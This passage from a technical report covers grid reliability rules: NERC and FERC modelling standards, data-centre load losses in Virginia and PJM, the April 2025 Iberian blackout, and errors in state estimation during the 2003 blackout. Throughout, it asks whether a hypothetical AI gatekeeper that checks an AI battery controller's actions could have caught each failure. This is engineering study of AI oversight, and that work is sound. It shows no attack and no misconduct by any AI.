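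About 20 per cent of plants also limited their reactive power in proportion to their output, at a power factor of 0.95. Under that limit, a solar plant producing 100 MW can supply or absorb about 33 Mvar of reactive power, but at 20 MW less than 7 Mvar. In the rural battery example, a nearby solar plant with this limit could do little to hold the voltage down at dusk, even if its inverters had plenty of capacity. A gatekeeper with an accurate model would correctly forbid the battery's full discharge, because the discharge would be safe only if the plant's owner changed the limit.

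### Who supplies, checks and accepts a model

In October 2023, before NERC sent out the worksheets, FERC issued Order No. 901, which required NERC to write standards for sharing data about inverter-based plants, validating their models, studying their effects and setting requirements for their performance. Henry (2026), in *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*, divides the work into four milestones. The first was a work plan. The second produced standards on plant performance and on recording disturbances, all approved by July 2025. The third dealt with models, and FERC approved that package on 19 February 2026.

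Three standards in the package cover most of a model's life cycle. Under MOD-032-2, planning coordinators and transmission planners jointly write the data requirements, and the companies that own plants, lines and local networks provide the data. These companies may have to submit standard library models, which any planner's software can run, or custom models of particular equipment, or both. In the 2025 report, NERC found that only a small share of plants had submitted both kinds, although it had called for both in its guidance.

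For model verification and validation, MOD-026-2 requires the owner of an individual plant to give the transmission planner a dynamic model, its parameters, supporting documents and information about later changes. The planner then decides whether the model is acceptable. This separation of roles would suit a gatekeeper well, because a battery owner who earns more from looser limits should not be able to install the model that sets them.

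MOD-033-3 covers the assembled model of a region. At least once every 24 months, the planning coordinator must compare the model's steady power flows with the grid's actual behaviour, and a simulated local disturbance with a real one. Reliability coordinators, which oversee large areas of the grid in real time, and transmission operators must provide the measurements.

Coordinators can make these comparisons more often, but even a good match for a whole region doesn't show that every plant in it is modelled accurately. Opposite errors in the models of two plants can cancel out, and a fault in one part of the region may barely disturb equipment in another.

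According to the Federal Register, the same package requires that the requirements reliability coordinators and operators set for models used in daily operation be consistent with the model submitted for planning, apart from modifications that operations require. This should stop two departments from keeping contradictory descriptions of one plant. But an error the planner misses can also pass into the control room's model, and a gatekeeper that used either model would then have the same error.

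NERC set a target of 1 January 2030 for fully implementing the modelling standards. The last milestone covers planning and operational studies, because even an accurate model won't show that a fault would trip a plant unless someone simulates that fault. FERC gave NERC until 4 November 2026 to file this milestone, and Henry described a workshop planned for May to help meet that deadline.

### Older plants whose makers no longer support a detailed model

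The main dispute over the 2026 package concerned EMT models, the kind that can represent trips like those at Odessa. MOD-026-2 requires owners of inverter-based plants to supply these models. It exempts the owner of a "legacy" plant, one that began commercial operation before the standard takes effect, if the manufacturer no longer supports an EMT model for the plant or if the transmission planner has not identified the plant as needing one.

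Six grid operators, covering Texas, New England, New York, the Midwest, the mid-Atlantic and the southern plains, supported the standard but asked FERC to remove the exemption for unsupported equipment. They pointed out that "legacy" would include plants still going through the connection process. They argued that if owners didn't provide a model, planners would have to obtain one without access to the plant or detailed knowledge of it, and that planners couldn't accurately assess a grid with many inverters using positive-sequence models alone. They also expected the exemption to give manufacturers less incentive to maintain models for a plant's whole life, and owners less power to insist on it.

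NERC replied that the exemption was narrow and that the alternative could be dangerous. Without the manufacturer's help, an owner would have to infer the plant's fast behaviour from extensive tests that deliberately stressed the plant while it was connected to the live grid. NERC suggested that planners use a generic EMT model with parameters from similar plants. It expected the number of exempt plants to shrink as new plants arrived with supported models.

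FERC sided with NERC. It found that the operators had not shown a reliability risk significant enough to justify removing the exemption, and it accepted that the testing would be costly and might endanger the grid. Owners must document their claim that the manufacturer has withdrawn support. FERC also said that the exemption does not release a company that wants to connect a new plant from any duty to provide a validated EMT model for the connection study.

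FERC's concern about testing is reasonable, but the borrowed parameters are a weak substitute. They assume that similar plants have similar settings, when NERC had just found that owners' model files often disagree with the settings of their own plants. A planner might accept that uncertainty in a study with a generous margin, but a gatekeeper would need to make the margin explicit, for example by assuming that an exempt plant may disconnect whenever a nearby fault pulls the voltage below a chosen level. If the plant produces 100 MW, the grid then needs 100 MW of reserve ready to replace it. Other grid users pay for this extra reserve, while the plant's owner saves the cost of a model.

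### Data centres that leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia and repeated automatic attempts to put the line back into service caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data-centre demand then fell by about 1,500 MW almost at once. The data centres' own equipment had moved them to backup power, although supply from the grid was still available. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and operators had to bring it down.

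NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, found that many of the backup systems count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, such a system moves the building to its own supply, and someone has to reconnect it to the grid by hand. This protects the servers, as the owners intended, but no one had designed how the buildings would respond as a group.

A world model that predicts demand from the present voltage alone will treat the third dip like the first, so it will mispredict what follows, whatever its parameters. To represent a counter of this sort, the model's state has to include the number of recent dips at each building. A run-time monitor would detect the error only after the third dip, when demand has already dropped.

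Two years later the same region had a much larger event. At about 7:55 am on 22 July 2026, more than 3 GW of demand dropped off the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, put the loss at about 3 per cent of PJM's demand at the time. The head of a company with a large sensor network told him that the grid took about 10 minutes to stabilise fully, though PJM reported no effect on reliability.

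By August the figure was 3.8 GW, and PJM called the event the largest of its kind in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). According to *PJM* (2026), an item on the gas-industry site Marcellus Drilling News, a routine transmission fault that the protection had cleared correctly triggered the event.

An AI that controls batteries could make such an event worse without breaking any rule in its specification. Suppose the gatekeeper approves five minutes of full discharge at 7:54 to help meet morning demand. A minute later the demand is gone, and the batteries are adding power to a grid that already has too much. Preventing this would require either a gatekeeper whose model includes the joint disconnection as a possible event or a faster control that can override the instruction.

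### When a change calls for new studies

NERC surveyed the industry about large loads through an alert in September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. It found that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for managing the risks of computational loads, its term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar facilities. Their long experience with factories and other conventional customers did not apply to buildings full of power electronics.

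On 4 May 2026 NERC followed up with a higher-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. The alert sets out seven "essential actions". Planners should model computing equipment separately from cooling, using the PERC1 data-centre model or one at least as capable. They should collect the settings of backup supplies and protective devices, the voltage and delay at which a building reconnects, and how quickly its demand can rise or fall. Transmission owners should install recorders and test new facilities, if possible by moving the voltage 10 per cent above and below nominal while the computers are running. Planners should then find the faults that could make many data centres drop off the grid at the same time.

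Under the existing connection standards, a planning coordinator defines which changes to a facility are "qualified changes", meaning they are large enough to require new studies of protection, stability and other matters. In the third action, NERC asks coordinators to extend that definition to three developments at computational loads.

A grid model of a data centre can become outdated as the site fills up with servers over several years. A study of the site at 100 MW gives little information about what would happen if 300 MW disconnected. The grid connection can look the same from outside even as the load grows.

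A change to settings or configuration can also qualify, whether it affects the electrical supply or the computers. If a technician reprogrammes the backup systems to transfer after two voltage dips instead of three, the data centre will respond differently to a fault even though its demand stays the same. The firmware reset on the rural battery was a similar change.

The third development is repurposing, such as turning a data warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine into a site for training AI models. The building may keep the same connection and peak demand, but thousands of processors can work and pause in step during AI training, so demand may swing in a way that the original study did not cover. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites significant oscillations and sudden load reductions by customers as a reason for the May alert. Both develop within seconds, leaving operators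 little or no time to respond.

The alert sets no numerical threshold for growth and describes repurposing only as a move to a "significantly different application", so each coordinator has to decide which changes count. Planners could be overwhelmed if every software update qualifies, but they could miss updates that matter if the definition is too narrow. Nuclear regulators and others have faced the same difficulty with their change rules.

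A gatekeeper could use a more precise test, because the assumptions in its proof have to be explicit. If the proof covers every backup system that tolerates at least two dips before transferring, a change from three dips to four is within the assumption and a change from three to one is not. The owner or the gatekeeper's software could check this automatically. A person would still have to judge changes that the assumptions don't mention, such as a new kind of backup system. The test would also work only if someone reported the change.

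The alert required grid companies to acknowledge it and answer NERC's questions by 3 August 2026, but it does not oblige them to carry out the actions, and NERC will not penalise companies that don't. NERC's July update overstates the alert's legal force by saying that companies "must implement" the actions. In the questionnaire, coordinators had to state whether their definition of a qualified change already covered the three developments. Those who planned to add them could give a date of 2026, 2027, 2028 or later.

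### Bringing data centres under the rules

NERC sent the May alert to planners, transmission companies and operators because data-centre owners were not registered with it and had no direct duties under its standards. A planner who needed the settings of a data centre's backup system had to get them indirectly, for example through the local transmission owner's connection requirements. Solar plant owners may not know their plants' settings either, but they have a legal duty to supply a model, which data-centre owners did not have.

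Six days before the 2026 loss in Virginia, FERC set a deadline for fixing this. In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), the commission told NERC to file a first set of standards for computational loads by 31 December, and said it expected the registration rules by the same date. NERC had already planned to finish both by then, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave. It also gave NERC until 1 March 2027 to produce a plan for further standards.

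The registration rules changed as NERC consulted the industry. The draft NERC described in May would have covered facilities of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kV, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment. In a notice of 19 August, NERC (2026) proposed two new categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, and invited comments until 18 September. As with power plants, the company that owns the equipment and the company that runs it could have separate duties.

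The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would cover computational loads of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Smaller sites can still matter if they share a backup design, since twenty 40 MW data centres, each below the threshold, would remove 800 MW of load if they disconnected together. A gatekeeper would have to get the smaller sites' settings some other way, or assume that they might all disconnect.

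NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM had been considering its own ride-through requirements since the July event. Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, estimates in its slides that FERC will approve the first NERC standards in early 2027. A standard for how computational loads must perform during a disturbance is due in the next phase.

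## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the voltage rules behind it

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Some plants' settings differed from what the grid operator assumed, as in North America, but the written rules were also out of date. They required most Spanish solar and wind plants to set their reactive power without regard to voltage, and allowed the voltage to rise almost to the level at which plants could disconnect. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, had proposed a new system of voltage control in June 2021, but the regulator did not approve one until 12 June 2025.

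The fullest investigation came from a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), engineers from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel, though its members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. The panel looked for technical causes and left liability to the national authorities. It published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026.

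### From oscillations to collapse

The day was mild and sunny. Wind and solar plants, mainly in the south-west, supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). Only ten conventional plants were available to control voltage, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west. Their location mattered because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. Its flow between two points is roughly proportional to the difference in voltage and inversely proportional to the distance, so a distant plant can absorb little of a local surplus.

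Between 12:03 and 12:08, voltage and power in Iberia oscillated at 0.63 Hz, which investigators traced to the controls of an inverter-based plant. A slower oscillation of about 0.2 Hz followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe. Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched the direct-current link between the two countries to constant power. Red Eléctrica also disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations.

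These steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. A live power line always produces some reactive power, and it absorbs more reactive power as it carries more current. With more lines in service and less power flowing to France, the lines absorbed less. Still, by 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV grid had settled below 420 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV.

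| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnect, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
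| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | Total collapse follows |

The quantified losses total about 2.7 GW, roughly a tenth of Spain's demand. Net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems tripped. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines it had fed carried less current.

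Plants began disconnecting before the voltage clearly passed the legal limit. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at the first Badajoz trip, though the panel thought the loss of generation might already have affected that reading. According to Bialek, Spanish transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, when they began to climb sharply.

As frequency fell, automatic schemes in both countries disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The schemes worked as designed but worsened the overvoltage, because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power. Investigators found that blocking the schemes would not have prevented the blackout.

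### Which plants had to control voltage

Operating procedure P.O. 7.4, which dates from 2000, covered conventional plants (gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric). According to Red Eléctrica, these plants had to regulate voltage dynamically, whatever their power output. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's press briefing, adds that a plant had to match its reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time. The procedure did not specify how fast a plant had to respond, and a plant paid nothing for missing the target.

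Several large generators failed to meet even this standard. Bialek describes the 75 per cent as a share of the reactive power requested, but the panel's briefing describes it as a share of time. On the panel's reading, a plant could miss its target for a quarter of the time and still comply, and the whole collapse took only about 90 seconds. A gatekeeper could therefore enforce the rule perfectly without being able to tell whether a plant would respond when needed.

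Under Royal Decree 413/2014, solar, wind and other renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power was proportional to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it produces. If plants with that setting cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high.

Many of these plants could have done more to control voltage. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, pointed out that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to have voltage-control capability but did not use it. In Portugal, renewable plants larger than 1 MW help to control voltage, and no Portuguese generation tripped before 12:33:18.

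According to Digital Substation, the 435 kV limit was older still and came from a 1998 procedure, P.O. 1.4. The harmonised European range for 400 kV grids ends lower, at 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. That left a margin of 0 to 5 kV between the highest voltage the operator could allow and the lowest at which a plant could legally disconnect. With a 420 kV limit, the margin would have been 15 to 20 kV.

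### Replacing the voltage rule

The new service began with a proposal from Red Eléctrica in June 2021. When the CNMC created a legal framework for the service in September 2022, it recorded several concerns about the proposed model (CNMC, 2025). A public consultation on changes to P.O. 7.4 and four related procedures ran from 18 November to 17 December 2024 (Smartgridsinfo, 2024). The blackout came a little over four months later.

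The approval in June 2025 did not immediately change how plants behaved. In October, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage. It also warned of risks to supply that month, and on 20 October the CNMC temporarily changed three other procedures. One change, published in the official gazette, BOE (2025), required more plants to follow preset ramps so that their output would not jump in steps. The regulator extended these measures several times, finally to 19 January 2026. It expected the new voltage service to start that month, as the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) explains. Meanwhile, Naturgy, a large generating company, had challenged the June decision in court.

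*Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had authorised 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of eligible renewable plants by the end of October 2026, 5 GW of it in the previous three months. The rest was still waiting more than sixteen months after the approval.

A gatekeeper's safety specification could have changed on the day the new rule took effect, but its world model would have had to change plant by plant, as each one switched control modes. If the world model had assumed from the start that all 32.5 GW would respond to voltage, it would have overstated the available voltage support, because most of those plants were not yet providing it. The gatekeeper would therefore need a dated record of each plant's control mode, and someone would have to confirm each switch.

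### What investigators could and could not reconstruct

In simulations, the panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. These results support the view that voltage control was the central problem. But the panel could not establish why most of the 928 MW lost at 12:33:17 disconnected, so a simulation presumably has to take those trips as given, as the BPA engineers did with the McNary generators in 1996.

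Much of the missing evidence would have come from the power plants. In extracts published in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the panel explains that the owners of some plants that tripped before the blackout had no fault recordings to provide. Some clocks were not synchronised well enough to establish the order of events, and the grid operators could not see every part of the system. Data from two inverter manufacturers linked rooftop solar trips to rising transmission voltages, but neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies monitored most rooftop systems.

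The investigation faced legal as well as technical obstacles. The Spanish government's committee relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and it asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their information. One agreed, six insisted on confidentiality, three wanted to approve the content first, and 57 gave no express permission, according to the report from the Gobierno de España. Researchers at NREL, a US national laboratory, did not have the operators' official measurements either, so *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade on a standard test grid with 39 connection points. Its code is public, so others can check the proposed mechanism, but a test grid cannot show which Spanish plant would trip at which voltage.

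The panel's recommendations are voluntary, but following them would fill many of these gaps. The panel recommends that operators share dynamic models across continental Europe and save a common snapshot of the grid immediately after a major event. It also recommends that they install more phasor measurement units, detect oscillations automatically, and monitor in real time how much reactive power remains available. Generators would use voltage control instead of a fixed power factor wherever possible, reactors would switch automatically, and Spain would apply the 420 kV limit strictly.

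The panel asks grid operators to check that plants' protection settings match what the system needs, and to investigate unexpected trips even on ordinary days. Investigating these trips would be especially useful for a gatekeeper, because it could reveal a wrong setting in the gatekeeper's model before a larger disturbance.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2025) puts much of the blame on generators. After its own investigation, it concluded that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the P.O. 7.4 rules. It said its scheduling calculations had assumed, as they did every day, that all plants would meet their obligations.

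The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica's scheduling and its actions that day. As reported in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, who heads their association, Aelec, argues that Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional plants with spinning machines) and had failed to correct a known weakness despite repeated warnings. EPRI gives some support to the point about scheduling. It found that fewer plants were controlling voltage than on any earlier day of 2025, and that Red Eléctrica had not replaced a unit that became unavailable. According to Bialek, the operator did call on a replacement, but it could not connect in time.

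The government's committee found that the grid lacked enough voltage control, that some units produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it, and that some plants tripped before the voltage passed the limits, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). Sara Aagesen, the deputy prime minister, said that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return. Solar associations reply that the law did not allow their members' plants to control voltage, as Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports.

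The panel's evidence supports part of each case. Conventional generators missed their targets, and many plants had protection settings that did not match the requirements. But Red Eléctrica operated its reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. It also assumed in its modelling that every plant would comply, which it could have tested by comparing the reactive power it requested with what plants delivered. According to pv magazine, operators could not see that gap in real time.

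In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the big generating companies for alleged "serious" breaches. Bialek reported no outcome by August.

### Would a gatekeeper have refused any of it?

Suppose a gatekeeper had enforced that morning's rules exactly as written and had assumed, as Red Eléctrica did, that every plant would comply. The middle column below comes from the investigations. The last column is inference, since no such gatekeeper existed.

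| Step | What investigators documented | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Running with ten plants for voltage control | Operators' calculations showed the grid could survive the loss of any single element | Approve, unless the planned number of plants was a firm minimum |
| Reconnecting lines and reducing exports | The steps followed an agreed protocol, and voltage stayed within Spanish limits | Approve |
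| Disconnecting reactors | Voltage was low during the oscillations | Approve |
| Cutting 500 MW of renewable output | Fixed power factor was the normal mode, and some plants had no limit on how fast they could ramp | Approve, if the plants had to ask |
| Disconnecting plants on overvoltage | At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements | No decision, because relays act on their own |
| Disconnecting customers as frequency fell | The schemes worked as designed but raised the voltage | Approve, or no decision if the scheme was automatic |

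The gatekeeper would probably have had its best chance to refuse before the oscillations began. Red Eléctrica calculates each day how many conventional plants it needs for voltage control. If the gatekeeper had treated that number as a firm minimum, it could have objected when one plant became unavailable. It could not have supplied a replacement plant, so the operator would have had to find a safe way to run with ten, perhaps by reducing solar output in the south-west.

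A gatekeeper that controlled grid connections could also have refused to connect plants whose protection settings broke the rules. It would have had to check the installed settings when a plant connected or changed them, because a relay reacts to high voltage automatically, without a command that the gatekeeper could refuse.

A run-time monitor might not have helped either if its alarm had relied on Europe's official incident scale. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times nominal for only 16 seconds. A passage reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) confirms that the earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. Because the scale exists to classify incidents, its thresholds can be far too slow for preventing them.

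Strict enforcement could have blocked a remedy. If an AI had proposed switching solar plants in the south-west to voltage control that morning, a gatekeeper whose specification followed the solar associations' interpretation of the law would have blocked the change. The plants would have kept their fixed power factor, and each fall in output would still have raised the voltage.

Lowering the limit to 420 kV would have helped only partly. EPRI found voltages above the normal range at several places during the morning, so a gatekeeper with the lower limit might have forced the operator to act earlier. But by 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kV again, so a check at that moment would have passed just before the collapse.

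A better specification would require the grid to withstand a plausible sudden change. For example, if plants cut their output by a total of 500 MW within a minute, the voltage at every substation would have to stay below the lowest trip setting of any plant there. The panel's finding about reactive reserves suggests that such a rule could have prevented the cascade if the gatekeeper's model contained the plants' real trip settings and not just the legal thresholds.

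Refusing the steps that raised the voltage would also have been risky. Operators took those steps to damp oscillations, and growing oscillations broke up the western North American grid in 1996. A gatekeeper with the stricter specification might have let the operator reconnect the lines only if enough reactors were ready to switch back in automatically. In Spain, operators had to connect the reactors by hand.

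An operator can usually apply a stricter limit than the law requires without waiting for the regulator, but it cannot always change how other companies' plants behave. Until solar plants are allowed to control voltage, the operator has to keep more conventional plants running or reduce solar output, and customers pay for this. The CNMC has since reported that Spain is using gas-fired plants less to manage grid constraints as Red Eléctrica authorises more renewable plants to control voltage.

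## Digital twins in grid control rooms

A gatekeeper with a sound voltage rule and correct plant settings can still approve a dangerous action if its model shows the wrong power lines in service. Grid operators have worked on this problem since about 1970. Software in their control rooms updates a model of the network every few minutes from switch positions and meter readings. Engineers now often call this a digital twin, meaning a model of a particular physical system that is kept current by a stream of measurements.

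People use the term "digital twin" loosely. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) reserves it for a model that both receives data from equipment and can control it automatically, and calls a model that only receives data a digital shadow. *A Review of Digital Twin Technology* (Till, Black and Liu, 2023) counts ordinary control-room software as a basic twin because the software's results guide how people run the grid. If an AI dispatched batteries through a gatekeeper that relied on this software, an error in the software's live model could affect the equipment before anyone checked the model.

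### From switch positions to voltages

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on a large outage in 2003, describes how the live model works:

1. **Collecting data.** Devices at substations and power plants report switch positions, voltages and power flows. A central computer polls them at intervals that range from a few seconds to several minutes.
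2. **Building the layout.** A program called a topology processor works out from the switch positions which lines, transformers and generators are connected.
3. **Estimating the state.** A state estimator calculates the voltages that best fit the readings.
4. **Testing for trouble.** Contingency analysis removes lines and generators from the model one at a time and looks for overloads or unacceptable voltages.

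Control-room software has to estimate the state of the grid because meters have errors and don't cover all of it. *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) defines that state as the size and angle of the voltage at every bus, a point where lines and equipment meet. The angle is the timing of the voltage wave relative to a reference, and differences in angle between buses drive power along the lines. From these values, the software can use circuit equations to calculate the flow on every line, including lines without meters.

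The standard method is weighted least squares. The estimator looks for the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the state is x, and σᵢ is the meter's standard error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. For example, if one meter on a line reads 100 MW with a standard error of 2 MW and another reads 106 MW with a standard error of 4 MW, the first has four times the weight, and the best estimate is 101.2 MW.

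On a real grid the equations are non-linear, so the software has to approach the answer in steps, which Chen (2014), in *Weighted-Least-Square(WLS) State Estimation*, sets out. It starts from a guess, calculates what every meter should read, and solves

(HᵀR⁻¹H) Δx = HᵀR⁻¹(z − h(x))

for a correction Δx to the state. H contains the sensitivity of each reading to each part of the state, and R contains the squared standard errors. The software repeats this until the corrections become negligible. If they never do, the estimator has failed to converge, and the control room has no new estimate.

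### Testing for bad data

Some misfit is normal because meters are noisy. If the model is right and the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. In the procedure that *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes, the software compares J with a threshold from that distribution. If J is too large, the software divides each reading's misfit by the standard deviation of that misfit to get a normalised residual. The reading with the largest normalised residual becomes suspect if that residual exceeds 3. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains that the software can then remove the reading and run the estimator again, repeating both steps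 until nothing fails.

With the threshold set at the 5 per cent level, a correct model fails the test in one run out of 20, or about 14 times a day if the estimator runs every five minutes. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger errors go undetected.

This procedure looks for faulty meters and takes the network layout as given. KTH's *Lecture 15 State Estimation* calls that a "strong assumption", and D'Antona (2016) considers the broader assumption that the grid model is known exactly to be far from true. Schweppe and Handschin (1974), in *Static state estimation in electric power systems*, had already listed faulty information about switches and circuit breakers as one of four sources of error. Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues (1975), in *Bad data analysis for power system state estimation*, treated the layout as a hypothesis that comes before the estimate. A large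 J can therefore also mean that the layout is wrong, as *pandapower* (2017), a paper on an open-source grid tool, points out.

### Two parallel lines, one of them open

Suppose two identical lines run side by side between substations A and B, with no other path between them. In the model both are closed, but a crew has opened one, and 100 MW flows on the other. Because the lines are identical, the model has to give them the same flow, f. If each line has a meter with a standard error of 2 MW, the readings are 100 and 0, ignoring noise, and the estimator minimises

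J = (100 − f)² / 2² + (0 − f)² / 2²

The best fit is f = 50, which gives J = 625 + 625 = 1,250. With two readings and one unknown, there is one degree of freedom, so the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84. J is far above this threshold, which makes the error obvious.

Finding its cause is harder. Both normalised residuals are about 35, so the test can't distinguish between the two meters. If the software discards the reading of 0, the other reading fits perfectly with 100 MW on each line, and the model has 200 MW flowing from A to B, twice the real amount. If it discards the reading of 100, the model has no power flowing. Both meters were right, so the only correct repair is to change the model's layout.

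With fewer meters, the error can disappear completely. The table assumes that every meter has a standard error of 2 MW.

| Meters | Best fit in the model | Misfit J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each line | 50 MW on each line | 1,250 | Error detected |
| One on the total, one on the closed line | 60 MW on each line | 500 | Error detected |
| One on the total, one on the open line | 40 MW on each line | 500 | Error detected |
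| One on the total only | 50 MW on each line | 0 | Error invisible |

The last row has one reading and one unknown, so the model can always match the reading exactly, leaving no degrees of freedom for a test. More accurate metering of the total would not help.

Suppose each line can carry 120 MW, and the gatekeeper's specification requires the grid to survive the loss of either one. A transfer of 120 MW is acceptable in the model because either line could carry it alone, but in reality the only closed line would already be full, and losing it would disconnect A from B. The gatekeeper could require every action to be safe whichever line is open, but combined with the rule about losing a line, this would forbid any transfer, so a second meter would be a much better solution.

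In *Enhanced State Estimation by Advanced Substation Monitoring*, Abur, Kezunovic and Meliopoulos (2002) explain that state estimators miss some wrong breaker positions because their network models omit the detailed layout inside substations and so can't use some of the measurements taken there. They developed software that checks each substation's data before sending it on. If current is flowing through a breaker reported as open, the software changes the status to closed. If a breaker is reported as closed but has no current for two readings in a row, despite a voltage difference across it, the software changes the status to open. If there is neither current nor a voltage difference, the breaker could be in either position, so the software keeps the reported status.

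They also built a two-stage estimator. The first stage runs as usual and identifies suspect substations, and the second models those substations breaker by breaker. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it works only if the first stage picks the right substation. They compared ways of picking it using 50 simulated layout errors on a 30-bus test grid.

Even a model that includes every breaker can have a switch's status wrong without the grid's readings revealing the error. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) gives the example of a generator that is producing no power. The present state of the grid is the same whether the generator's switch is open or closed. The error is harmless when the model only describes the present, but a gatekeeper also has to predict what will happen next. If it counts on an idle battery to replace a lost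 power plant and the battery's switch is actually open, the replacement power will not arrive.

### A wrong line status on 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and into Ontario. It began at FirstEnergy, a utility whose reliability coordinator, MISO, oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest. MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. That afternoon, the estimator was disabled, partly because MISO's model showed two lines in service that were actually out.

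| Time | MISO's live model | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimate has an unacceptably large mismatch | A 230 kV line is out, but nobody has linked its status to the estimator |
| 13:00–13:07 | An analyst corrects the status and gets good results, but forgets to switch the five-minute trigger back on | |
| 13:31 | Not running | A 597 MW generator near Cleveland trips |
| 14:02 | Not running | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips |
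| 14:14 | Not running | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails at about this time |
| 14:40 | Staff restore the trigger, but the estimator can't solve, because Stuart–Atlanta is still in service in the model | |
| 15:05 | No valid estimate | FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:29 | An operator phones PJM to check Stuart–Atlanta and learns that it is out | |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis succeeds in a manual run | |
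| 16:04 | Automatic operation is fully restored | |
| 16:06 | | The Sammis–Star line trips and the uncontrolled cascade begins |

The Task Force considered MISO's estimator and contingency analysis effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, despite the good results at around 13:00. The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it mattered because MISO's model still included the line and so no longer matched the power flows in its area.

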